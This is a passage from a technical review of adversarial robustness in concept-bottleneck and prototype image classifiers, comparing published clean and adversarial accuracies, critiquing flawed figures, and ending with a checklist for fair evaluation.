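| VOC2007 | 86.90% / 17.22% | 86.29% / 47.59% | 86.66% / 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 87.19% / 36.22% | 82.53% / 54.33% | 85.22% / 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 83.75% / 18.89% | 81.10% / 49.60% | 81.73% / 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 79.48% / 4.35% | 79.48% / 42.82% | 78.74% / 42.40% |
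| Location 100 | 93.88% / 26.64% | 91.16% / 62.40% | 91.24% / 55.27% |

Adding the guide map to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points on average over these seven sets and lowered adversarial accuracy by 2.0 points. It therefore shifted the balance toward clean accuracy, as a smaller β does in TRADES. On the eighth set, Caltech101, it raised adversarial accuracy from 97.3% to 98.2%. The results vary a lot between sets. On LabelMe, the guide map raised clean accuracy by almost five points without lowering adversarial accuracy. Chen and colleagues write that adversarial training without the guide map may be a reasonable choice for users who do not need explanations.

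The table also shows the usual loss of clean accuracy when L_adv is added to a network that already has the guide map. Clean accuracy fell on six of the seven sets, and by 1.1 points on average over all seven. This loss does not show in the comparison with standard training, because the blended pictures and the other additions raise clean accuracy. The loss is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, possibly because the networks were pretrained, the tasks have only five or ten classes, and the budget is lower.

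The study also argues theoretically that the method is more robust than ordinary adversarial training. It proves that predictions change less when a network is less sensitive to the background and its explanations vary more smoothly, but it assumes that explanation-guided training produces networks with these two properties. The proof also treats the explanation as the gradient of the output, whereas the experiments use Grad-CAM, which is a different quantity.

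Better guide maps might help more. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale copies with maps drawn by people, the clean accuracy of a network trained on a different dataset rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 pictures. They don't report adversarial accuracy for this version, although it is the one that contains human knowledge about the objects.

### The comparisons side by side

The table shows the change, in percentage points, from the model without the structure to the model with it. The structure raised adversarial accuracy only in comparisons without adversarial training.

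| Study and structure | Adversarial training | Attack | Compared with | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues: sequential bottleneck, birds | No | PGD, 0.005 | Same network without concept labels | Lower | +10.7 |
| Rasheed and colleagues: bottleneck models, birds | Yes | PGD, several budgets | Same network without concept labels | Not stated | About −9 |
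| Chen and Zhao: neighbourhood rule, five digits | No | PGD on one digit, 0.11 | Same concept model without the rule | +0.1 | More than +40 |
| Chen and Zhao: neighbourhood rule, traffic signs | No | PGD on one attribute, several budgets | Same concept model without the rule | −0.1 | About 0 |
| RobustBench: MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | Yes | AutoAttack and adapted PGD, 8/255 | Same weights without MeanSparse | −0.1 and 0.0 | −0.6 and −2.1 |
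| RobustBench: MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | Yes | AutoAttack and adapted PGD, 8/255 | Same weights without MeanSparse | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Khalid and Paaßen: Lipschitz penalty and prototypes | No | One step, several budgets | Ordinary network with the same convolutional layers | About 0 | Higher |
| Chen and colleagues: guide map, seven sets | Yes | PGD, 0.02 | Same training without the guide map | +1.3 on average | −2.0 on average |

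## Attacks on the concept layer and penalties meant to stabilise it

Adversarial accuracy measures whether a concept bottleneck model predicts the right class under attack, not whether it predicts the right concepts. If an attack makes the model report black wings on a white-winged bird, but the model still names the right species, the image counts as correctly classified. A false explanation like this could mislead anyone who relies on it, such as a doctor checking why a model graded a knee x-ray as severe.

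Attackers can do this because many lists of concepts lead to the same class. Suppose a model labels a bird "hawk" whenever

2 × hooked beak + brown wings + long tail > 2

and all three concept scores are 1, so the sum is 4. An attacker who lowers the score for the long tail to 0 still leaves a sum of 3, and the label stays "hawk". An ordinary network also has internal features that can change without affecting the class, but nobody reads them as reasons.

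### Changing the concepts but not the class

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, looked for small pixel changes that alter the concepts as much as possible while the predicted class stays the same. Their erasure attack removes a concept the model had detected, their introduction attack adds concepts it had not, and their confounding attack does both. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) applies the same constraint when attacking models that recognise unfamiliar classes by their attributes, because a drop in correct class predictions could trigger a security warning.

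As a defence, Sinha and colleagues apply adversarial training to the concepts. For each training picture, PGD looks for the perturbation within the budget that causes the largest concept error. The model then minimises

L = L_class + λ · L_concept + α · L_adv

where L_adv is the concept loss on the attacked picture. (Their pseudocode uses the class loss there instead, so it is unclear which version they ran.) They combined this with joint training and with a hybrid schedule, which trains only the concept detectors for the first half and the whole model afterwards. The results for the bird photographs were:

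| Training | Clean class accuracy | Clean concept accuracy | Concepts erased by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 81% | 87% | 66% |
| Sequential | 76% | 93% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 79% | 89% | 59% |
| Joint, with attacked concepts | 73% | 81% | 32% |
| Hybrid, with attacked concepts | 72% | 82% | 23% |

The defence cut successful erasures by more than half, but it lowered clean class accuracy by seven or eight percentage points. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without it as similar, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Concept predictions also became less accurate on unaltered bird pictures, so the explanations were more stable but more often wrong. On knee x-rays, however, the concept error fell slightly. Erasures there dropped from 62% to 5% with joint training, while the average error in the severity grade rose from 0.38 to 0.44.

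The absolute attack rates are uncertain because the stated attack settings don't fit the results. The stated limit for birds is 0.2, or 51/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is more than six times the usual limit. But the stated 1,000 steps of 0.0001 can't move any value by more than 0.1, so raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 should have had no effect. It increased erasures in the joint model from 65% to 99%, so at least one of these settings must be wrong. The comparison between models is probably more reliable, since they all faced the same attack.

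The results of Sinha and colleagues show that attackers can manipulate explanations. They do not show that a bottleneck makes the predicted class easier to attack, because the study did not measure class accuracy under an attack on the class and tested no network without concepts.

### The SPECTRA penalty

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, tries to stabilise the model with a penalty called SPECTRA, which requires no attacked pictures. It concerns changes to the concept scores themselves. If the last layer gives class i the score w_i · c + b_i for a list of concept scores c, the shortest change that brings class t level with the correct class y has length

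ρ = [(w_y − w_t) · c + b_y − b_t] / ‖w_y − w_t‖

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator measures how strongly the concepts affect that lead. SPECTRA adds −λ · log(1 + ρ²) to the training loss, which rewards large distances. Sridhar tested it on 15 bird species with 312 concepts and a ResNet-18:

| Penalty strength λ | Clean accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
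| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

Sridhar summarises SPECTRA as raising the required perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200 while keeping clean accuracy within 2.2%, but these two figures come from different models. The model that lost about two points of accuracy has a required perturbation of 14.30, and the one above 4,200 lost 10.6 points. Small differences in accuracy are also weak evidence here, because the 15 species have fewer than 900 photographs in total for training and testing.

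A distance of 4,200 is impossible if the model works as described. Each concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest boundary were further than that from the scores of a correctly labelled picture, every possible list of scores would get the same label. The model would then be right on about 7% of pictures, not 61.6%.

Scaling could produce such a number if the scores were not actually limited to this range. Multiplying every concept score by 10,000 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10,000 makes every distance 10,000 times as long, but it leaves all predictions unchanged and makes the classifier no harder to attack by changing pixels.

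Flat gradients are another possibility. When w_y and w_t are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero, and a difference between b_y and b_t can still keep class y ahead. The distance is then very large because the concepts hardly affect the choice between the two classes, and the model never predicts t in place of y. If the model stopped predicting some classes in this way, that would also be consistent with the falling accuracy. Sridhar defines the measure by the nearest competing class, which would rule out this explanation, but the training formulas do not specify which class t is. The published figures are not enough to determine what happened.

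Even a correctly measured distance ρ between concepts is little evidence of how well a classifier resists pixel changes. If the concept detectors have Lipschitz constant L, an attacker must change the picture by at least ρ/L, as in Khalid and Paaßen's proof, but Sridhar does not report L. If L were 1,000, a distance of 14.3 would guarantee resistance only to changes smaller than 0.0143. The published procedure also computes the penalty from the labelled concepts, so the penalty acts directly only on the last layer and does not train the detectors to resist pixel changes.

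Sridhar also states a theorem that a larger change in concept space always requires a larger change in the picture. This is false. Suppose one concept score changes by 1 for each unit of change in one pixel, and another changes by 10 for each unit of change in a second pixel. Changing the first score by 1 takes a pixel change of 1, while changing the second by 2 takes a pixel change of only 0.2.

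Sridhar shows results for pixel attacks on only two example photographs, one attacked with PGD and the other with random noise, and gives no adversarial accuracy. SPECTRA's model kept its label on both, and the unpenalised model did not. If the penalty flattened the model's gradients, PGD's failure would not be evidence of robustness.

### An attempt to reconcile the findings

Rasheed and colleagues found that a bottleneck can protect the class prediction against some attacks, while Sinha and colleagues found the concepts easy to change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that such results only seem to conflict, because the studies perturb and measure different things. The paper compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept model built on the same pretrained network.

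Their pictures come from an image generator, which turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture. An extra layer inside the generator represents 15 bird concepts. They could alter a picture either by shifting the latent vector, which changes the picture gradually, or by switching concepts on or off and generating the picture again. They kept only pictures on which the two models agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. Both models therefore have 100% clean accuracy on these pictures, so the comparison cannot show whether using concepts lowers it.

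| Test on generated birds | Ordinary network | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels changed by a random latent shift of 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Labels changed by five random concept switches | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Guaranteed latent radius, noise of 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Adversarial accuracy, latent attack of 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial accuracy, latent attack of 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial accuracy, concept attack of 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
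| Adversarial accuracy, concept attack of 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

Under random perturbations, the concept model changed its label more often in all nine settings. Because one of nine tests may look significant by chance, Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Only the difference for five concept switches remained significant. Even that result comes from a single pair of trained networks, tested on five overlapping samples from the same pool of pictures.

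In these tests, a classifier can be right to change its label. If the generator redraws a bird with five attributes changed, the new picture may show another species. This possibility also makes the concept attacks hard to compare with pixel attacks at 8/255.

The guaranteed radius comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the most common class gets a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up p_B, no latent change shorter than

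R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the smoothed answer. Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.128. The ordinary network had the larger average radius at all four noise levels. An equivalent guarantee for concept switches was almost worthless on birds. The average radius was below 0.01 switches for both models, so hardly any picture had a guarantee against even one.

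The gradient attack, which applied one of AutoAttack's two PGD variants to the generator and classifier together, gave a different result. The concept model resisted it better in latent space but worse in concept space. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck moves a model's sensitivity elsewhere instead of reducing it overall. The latent-space advantage rests on a single attack, which they describe as a stress test and not a head-to-head comparison. The rounding of the percentages suggests that they attacked 200 pictures, in which case the three-point difference under the stronger concept attack could be due to chance.

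Smoothing traded clean accuracy for adversarial accuracy. It raised the concept model's adversarial accuracy under the stronger concept attack from 41% to 55.5% but lowered its clean accuracy from 100% to 82.5%. The ordinary network gained the same 14.5 points of adversarial accuracy and lost only 11.5 points of clean accuracy.

In further tests on everyday objects, Zhang, Hu and colleagues added classes that resemble the existing ones. The ResNet-50 concept model was often more stable than the ordinary network, and they suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful for such tasks. Their results with another architecture, DenseNet-161, are evidence against this. With ten similar classes added and a latent shift of 0.3, the concept model changed its label about 10% of the time and the ordinary network about 7%.

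They describe no adversarial training for any of these models. Their distinction between classes and concepts explains why Rasheed and colleagues' results differ from Sinha and colleagues'. It does not explain why the ordinary network in Rasheed and colleagues' work overtook the bottlenecks after adversarial training, since they compared the two kinds of model on class predictions.

### Explanations by example

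Prototype-based networks explain a decision by comparing parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. In the available comparison, Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied four random perturbations to generated images of birds, and the prototype-based network PixPNet changed its label more often than the ResNet-50 under each one. Under the mildest, PixPNet changed its label 28.7% of the time and the ResNet-50 24.0%.

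Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, show that clean accuracy is a poor measure of such explanations. They replaced the stored bird parts in ProtoViT, a network that recognises bird species, with parts of cars, then briefly retrained the network. The most accurate version's clean accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%, although its explanations now showed headlights and car doors. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

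Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, a prototype network for medical images. They trained it to change its diagnosis whenever a small patch appeared in a corner of the picture, with a penalty that kept the displayed explanation close to the original. In one version for skin lesions, clean accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%, while the patch changed 91% of diagnoses. This attacker can alter the model or its training, so the result doesn't measure resistance to small pixel changes. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottlenecks to be safer because people can compare named concepts with the picture, but they know of no backdoor experiments that test this.

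### Training on broken rules

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attack the relationship between concepts and class. They use rules about concepts to create training examples, whereas Chen and Zhao correct the model's answer. An attack can break the rule that a stop sign must be octagonal by producing an image that the network still labels "stop sign" but in which it no longer detects an octagon.

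They train ordinary classifiers, then add simple linear detectors that read concepts such as "red" or "circle" from the hidden layers. They then retrain the classifier on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, using either ordinary PGD or attacks that break the rules. This is a fairly direct test of whether concept knowledge improves adversarial training. The table gives F1 scores for traffic signs. An F1 score combines the rates of missed and false detections, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

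| Network | Clean: PGD retraining | Clean: rule retraining | Under PGD: PGD retraining | Under PGD: rule retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| Vision transformer | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |
| VGG-16 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.943 | 0.938 |

On average, rule retraining raised the clean score by 0.006 and lowered the score under PGD by 0.083. Dankworth and colleagues call the robustness of rule retraining mostly competitive, which is fair for ResNet-8 and VGG-16 but not for the other three networks. However, the test favours PGD retraining, because the PGD-retrained networks had trained on the same kind of attack.

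A weaker training attack may explain part of the gap. On the original LeNet-5, PGD changed the class on 94% of pictures and the rule attack on 69%. The lower rate is unsurprising because the rule attack also has to account for concepts. On M3, the rates were 89% and 77%. But on the vision transformer, which had the largest gap, both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of pictures.

The scores under attack are probably too high. The attack budget of 0.3 is almost ten times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.94 at that budget would be extraordinary for colour pictures. The attacked pictures may have been made for the original networks and reused on the retrained ones, which would withstand them much more easily than pictures made to attack the retrained networks themselves.

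Rule retraining was more useful against a misleading shortcut. Dankworth and colleagues pasted a coloured square revealing the class into each traffic sign picture. After retraining, the vision transformer's clean score was 0.939 with the rules and 0.926 with PGD. For ResNet-8, the scores were 0.881 and 0.861.

Of these experiments, only Dankworth and colleagues' measured the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy after adversarial training both with and without concept knowledge, and the results give no sign that concepts remove it. Sinha and colleagues measured how much clean accuracy a model loses when its concepts become harder to manipulate, but not whether its class predictions become more robust. SPECTRA's distances and the experiments with replaced prototypes and backdoors concern the reliability of a model's explanations, which can improve without the model classifying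 more attacked images correctly.

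## How to report clean and adversarial accuracy fairly

In a hypothetical comparison, an adversarially trained ordinary network has 85% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy, and a concept model has 88% and 47%. The ordinary network may be able to reach a similar compromise. If training it against a slightly weaker attack gives 88% and 48%, it matches the concept model's clean accuracy and its adversarial accuracy is one point higher, so the concept structure gave no gain.

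Small changes in training can cause such shifts. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that had 82.5% clean accuracy and 48.5% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. When they let the training attack stop before its last step, clean accuracy rose to 86.5% and adversarial accuracy fell to 46.6%. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker test, adversarial accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so a report using PGD alone would have shown a four-point gain in clean accuracy with little loss in adversarial accuracy.

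### Comparing curves

Each method therefore needs several trained networks, not one. For ordinary adversarial training, researchers can vary the training budget, or β if they use TRADES. For the concept model, they should vary the same setting and also the strength of the concept penalty. They then attack every network at the same test budget and plot clean accuracy on one axis and adversarial accuracy on the other. The structure helps wherever its curve lies above the ordinary one. With more settings, the invented case might look like this:

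| Clean accuracy | Ordinary network: adversarial accuracy | Concept model: adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 50% | 48% |
| 88% | 48% | 47% |
| 91% | 41% | 44% |

The concept model is worse at 85% and 88% clean accuracy but three points better at 91%. It would therefore be useful to someone who needs very high clean accuracy, but the original pair of results could not show this.

The settings should be close together. A system can achieve, on average, any point on the straight line between two networks on the plot by choosing one of them at random for each picture. Choosing equally often between the ordinary networks with 85% and 91% clean accuracy gives 88% clean and at least 45.5% adversarial accuracy. But a network trained for that point may do better, and here it reaches 48%. Without that network in the comparison, the concept model's 47% would look like a gain of 1.5 points.

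A second kind of curve shows how one network's accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) replaced the training attack with a less compute-intensive penalty on the directions in which a network's output is most sensitive. They tested it on MNIST with AutoAttack. Each budget in the table is the ℓ2 length of the change divided by the ℓ2 length of the picture.

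| Budget | Standard training | Penalty | PGD training, 3 steps | PGD training, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.050 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.100 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At a budget of 0.010, the penalty looks as good as 40-step adversarial training, but at 0.150 it is almost 16 points behind. The norm also matters. The 40-step network's adversarial accuracy falls from 76.0% to 47.8% under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.150, which allows an ℓ2 change of up to 4.2 instead of about 1.4.

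*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending this curve until accuracy reaches zero. This can reveal a faulty attack. For example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so if a classifier still appears to do better than guessing, the attack is faulty.

### Averages and ratios

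Some papers combine the two accuracies into one score. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses their mean and a score called NRR, whose values match the harmonic mean, 2CA/(C + A), where C is clean accuracy and A is adversarial accuracy. In one comparison, a stronger training attack raised adversarial accuracy from 50.7% to 50.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, so the mean fell from 66.4% to 64.2%. A lower score is reasonable because the loss was much larger than the gain, but a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell that adversarial accuracy rose.

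The mean also contains a hidden assumption about how often attacks happen. If a share q of all pictures is attacked, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · C + q · A

The mean is this formula with q = 0.5, and it gives 67.5 for both of the original networks in the invented example. If only 1% of pictures are attacked, the ordinary network gets 84.7% right and the concept model 87.6%. If every picture is attacked, the ordinary network is three percentage points ahead. The harmonic mean ranks the ordinary network higher, by 63.0 to 61.3, but this ranking is no better justified than the mean's tie.

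The ratio A/C is even worse, because a classifier that gives the same answer for every picture gets a perfect ratio of 1. On ten equally common classes, its clean and adversarial accuracy are both 10%. Bunzel chooses not to combine the gain and the loss into one number because the trade-off has two dimensions. A combined score can appear alongside both accuracies, but it should not replace them.

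### Matched baselines

A study of a concept model needs at least four networks: an ordinary network and a concept model, with one version of each given standard training and one given adversarial training. The ordinary network with standard training is the baseline for measuring how much clean accuracy is lost in gaining robustness. Without it, as Bunzel points out, a clean accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of two points or ten. The ordinary network with adversarial training is needed to test whether the concepts add anything to the usual defence. Without that comparison, Rasheed and colleagues' bird experiment would have supported the opposite conclusion.

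A fifth network, which learns the concepts only as an extra task, can separate the effect of the concept labels from that of the structure. Comparisons of adversarial training methods conventionally allow no extra data, as Wang and colleagues note, and concept labels arguably break that rule. The report should also give the number of weights, the number of training images and any pretraining.

Training settings can matter as much as the method. Pang and colleagues compared published procedures and found weight decay ranging from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and very different batch sizes. A slightly different weight decay alone could lower adversarial accuracy by more than 7%. They also changed how batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, works while the training attack runs. In six architectures, this raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed adversarial accuracy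 under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. A team that made this change only in its concept model could easily credit the concepts with the gain. A fair comparison uses the same settings for both models where possible, and gives each model the same number of tuning attempts where the settings have to differ.

Fair comparisons should also match computation. Johnson and Rim's penalty took 12.7 seconds per pass through the training set, compared with 110.5 for 40-step adversarial training. Three-step training is a fairer comparison because it takes about 13.4 seconds by their estimate. Three-step training matched the penalty at small perturbation budgets and was 12 points more robust at 0.150. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares more than twenty fast methods, reports training time and memory alongside both accuracies.

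The result of a comparison can also depend on when training stops. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that a CIFAR-10 network's adversarial accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Stopping at the peak let ordinary adversarial training match TRADES, which many had seen as a substantial improvement. Comparing one method's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with another's last can therefore create an apparent gain of about eight percentage points.

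Choosing the best checkpoint on the test pictures leaks information about them into the result. Rice and colleagues instead held back 1,000 training pictures and chose the checkpoint that did best on those. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% adversarial accuracy on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points below the 53.3% from choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself. Both reported accuracies must come from the same checkpoint, since the one with the best clean accuracy may not be the most robust.

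### Sampling error and repeated runs

A test set is a sample, so a measured accuracy p on n pictures has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 0.9 points on 10,000 pictures, 1.3 on 5,000 and 2.8 on 1,000. Researchers often run slow attacks on only 1,000 pictures, so a one-point difference between two such results is very weak evidence of a real difference.

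Testing both networks on the same pictures allows a more sensitive comparison. Pictures that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so a paired test uses only the rest. Suppose that, out of 10,000 pictures, only the concept model is right on 280 and only the ordinary network on 200. The concept model leads by 80 pictures, or 0.8 points. McNemar's test calculates

(280 − 200) / √(280 + 200) = 3.65

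If the networks were equally good, a lead in either direction would give a value above 1.96 less than 5% of the time, so this lead is probably real. If each network were tested on a separate set of 10,000 pictures, the interval for the difference would be about 1.3 points either way, too wide to detect this lead. Pairing helps less when the networks disagree more. If they disagreed on 4,000 pictures, split 2,040 to 1,960, the same lead would give a value of only 1.26.

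The same test works for adversarial accuracy if researchers record which pictures the classifier still labels correctly under all the attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend this record for another reason. Two attacks may each leave 70% of pictures correctly labelled but fool the classifier on entirely different ones, so only 40% are labelled correctly under both. Reporting 70% would then greatly overstate robustness.

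None of this accounts for variation between training runs. A paired test compares two particular networks, but a claim about concept structure is about a method, so each method needs several runs from different random starting weights. If adversarial accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each method has three runs, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages is about plus or minus 0.7 points. Many published gains are no larger than that. Reporting only the best run also biases the comparison. Johnson and Rim chose their network from 25 random starts by its accuracy on validation pictures, which is fair only if the competing methods also get 25 starts.

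### Misleading gradients

Suppose a concept model rounds each concept score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class. A tiny change to the picture almost never changes a rounded score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The measured adversarial accuracy could then equal the clean accuracy, although a slightly larger change might flip several concepts.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradient. The gradient may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. It may be random, because the network adds noise to each picture, or it may shrink to nothing or grow out of control in a very long calculation. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven hid their gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially.

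An attacker can work around each type. For a step such as rounding, the attacker uses the gradient of a smooth substitute, as in the stronger attack on MeanSparse. Against random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For the long calculation, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient need not pass through it.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. All of them are results that a properly working attack should not produce:

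| Warning sign | Why it suggests a failed attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps | More steps should find at least as many errors |
| Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| An attack without a budget limit does not always succeed | The attacker could replace the whole picture |
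| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses | The gradient should lead to errors more reliably than chance |
| A larger budget does not increase success | It includes every change that the smaller budget allows |

Carlini and colleagues also check whether an attack ran for enough steps. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack succeed more often, it needed more. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, white-box attacks generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

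A model can pass all five checks and still have misleading gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise treating a pass as proof, particularly for defences that add random noise. At a budget of 0.075, Johnson and Rim's network had 94.9% accuracy under direct attack and 97.3% on adversarial examples made for a second network trained in the same way. This is encouraging, because a direct attack should lower accuracy more than a borrowed one when gradients are sound. The evidence is limited, though, because borrowed attacks are often weak and a direct attack can easily do more damage.

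### Attacks designed for the model

AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but researchers developed the standard attacks on ordinary networks, and any unusual component can make them less effective. This is why MeanSparse seemed to improve robustness until RobustBench used an adaptive attack, which is one designed with full knowledge of a particular defence.

Even a test with an adaptive attack can overstate a defence's adversarial accuracy. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their creators had already tested with adaptive attacks, and lowered the accuracy of every one below what had been claimed. The new attacks were usually simpler than the original ones, and no single attack would have worked against all thirteen.

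One of these defences is directly relevant to sparse features because it keeps only the largest activations in each layer, like the sparse network on RobustBench. Its creators reported 50.0% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture made the loss jump, so the gradient at a single point was useless for an attack. When they averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the picture at each step of their attack, adversarial accuracy fell to 0.16%. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 still classifies nearly half of the pictures correctly under attack, so the added structure had destroyed the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the training attack could not find the adversarial examples either.

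A second defence used error-correcting codes. It contained a step that took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result, which changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients unstable. Removing the step allowed attacks to break the defence.

For a concept model, the attacker should start with the loss of the final class and pass gradients through the whole model, using smooth substitutes for any rounding or rules. Also targeting the few concepts that most affect the class may strengthen the attack. Further checks include a gradient-free attack and adversarial examples from the matched ordinary network. Another check is to attack the model with the protective component switched off. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If the model is adversarially trained, the attack used in training needs the same care.

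These attacks should supplement AutoAttack, since a custom attack may be weaker. On Johnson and Rim's standard network, 20 runs of 1,000-step PGD succeeded on 9.8% of images at a budget of 0.100, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.0%.

### Datasets that are too easy

Johnson and Rim's four MNIST networks have clean accuracies between 99.43% and 99.53%. The largest difference is 0.10 points, or ten pictures out of 10,000, while sampling error alone is about 0.14 points either way. Johnson and Rim call the ranking inconclusive and suggest that the usual loss of clean accuracy may not be visible because nearly every answer is already correct.

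The standard network makes only 52 mistakes, so doubling them or removing them all would change clean accuracy by just half a point. Robust features are also nearly sufficient for MNIST, so a network can do without the fragile ones and lose little accuracy. MNIST results therefore carry over poorly to photographs. In the TRADES experiments, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MNIST and almost ten on CIFAR-10 over the same range of β.

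A very small budget creates a similar problem for adversarial accuracy. At 0.010, even the network with standard training keeps 99.17% adversarial accuracy, which leaves the penalty and 40-step training almost no room to improve. Their equal performance at that budget is therefore weak evidence for the penalty. At 0.100 and above, the methods' results differ clearly on the same dataset.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues hit this ceiling on RIVAL-10, a dataset of everyday objects in ten classes. After randomised smoothing in latent space, the ordinary network and the concept model both had 100% accuracy at every noise level, and their guaranteed radii were nearly identical, so they added more classes to make the task harder. A study of the trade-off should first confirm that ordinary adversarial training loses several points of clean accuracy on the chosen dataset, because otherwise there is no loss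 for a concept model to avoid.

### Concept accuracy

A concept model also needs its concept accuracy reported, both on unaltered pictures and under two kinds of attack. The first is meant to change the predicted class, and tests whether the explanation fails along with the answer. The second, used in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, is meant to change the concepts while keeping the class the same, and tests whether an attacker can falsify the explanation unnoticed.

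Average concept accuracy can be misleading when most concepts are rare. If red wings appear on 10% of birds, a detector that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the accuracy on pictures with the concept and the accuracy on pictures without it. This detector would then score 50%.

The number of concepts that change is also an incomplete measure. On generated images of birds, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it did not fully account for how often the predicted class changed, and that the average distance the model's concept scores moved was a better guide. But such distances depend on the scale of the scores, so they cannot replace accuracy under a stated change to the pixels. This dependence on scale may also explain SPECTRA's impossible figures.

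### Checklist

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Norm, budget, attacker's knowledge and attack settings | Comparing results from different tests |
| Ordinary and concept models, each with standard and adversarial training | Crediting concepts with the effect of adversarial training |
| Data, labels, model size, computation and tuning effort | Mistaking extra resources for a better method |
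| Both accuracies at several training settings | Mistaking a different compromise for progress |
| Accuracy at several attack budgets | Hiding a collapse under slightly stronger attacks |
| Checkpoints chosen on held-out training pictures | Fitting the result to the test set |
| Several runs, with intervals and paired tests | Mistaking chance for a gain |
| AutoAttack, an adaptive attack and gradient checks | Mistaking a failed attack for robustness |
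| A dataset on which the ordinary network loses clean accuracy | Claiming to remove a loss that never occurred |
| Concept accuracy, clean and under both attacks | Trusting explanations that an attacker can change |
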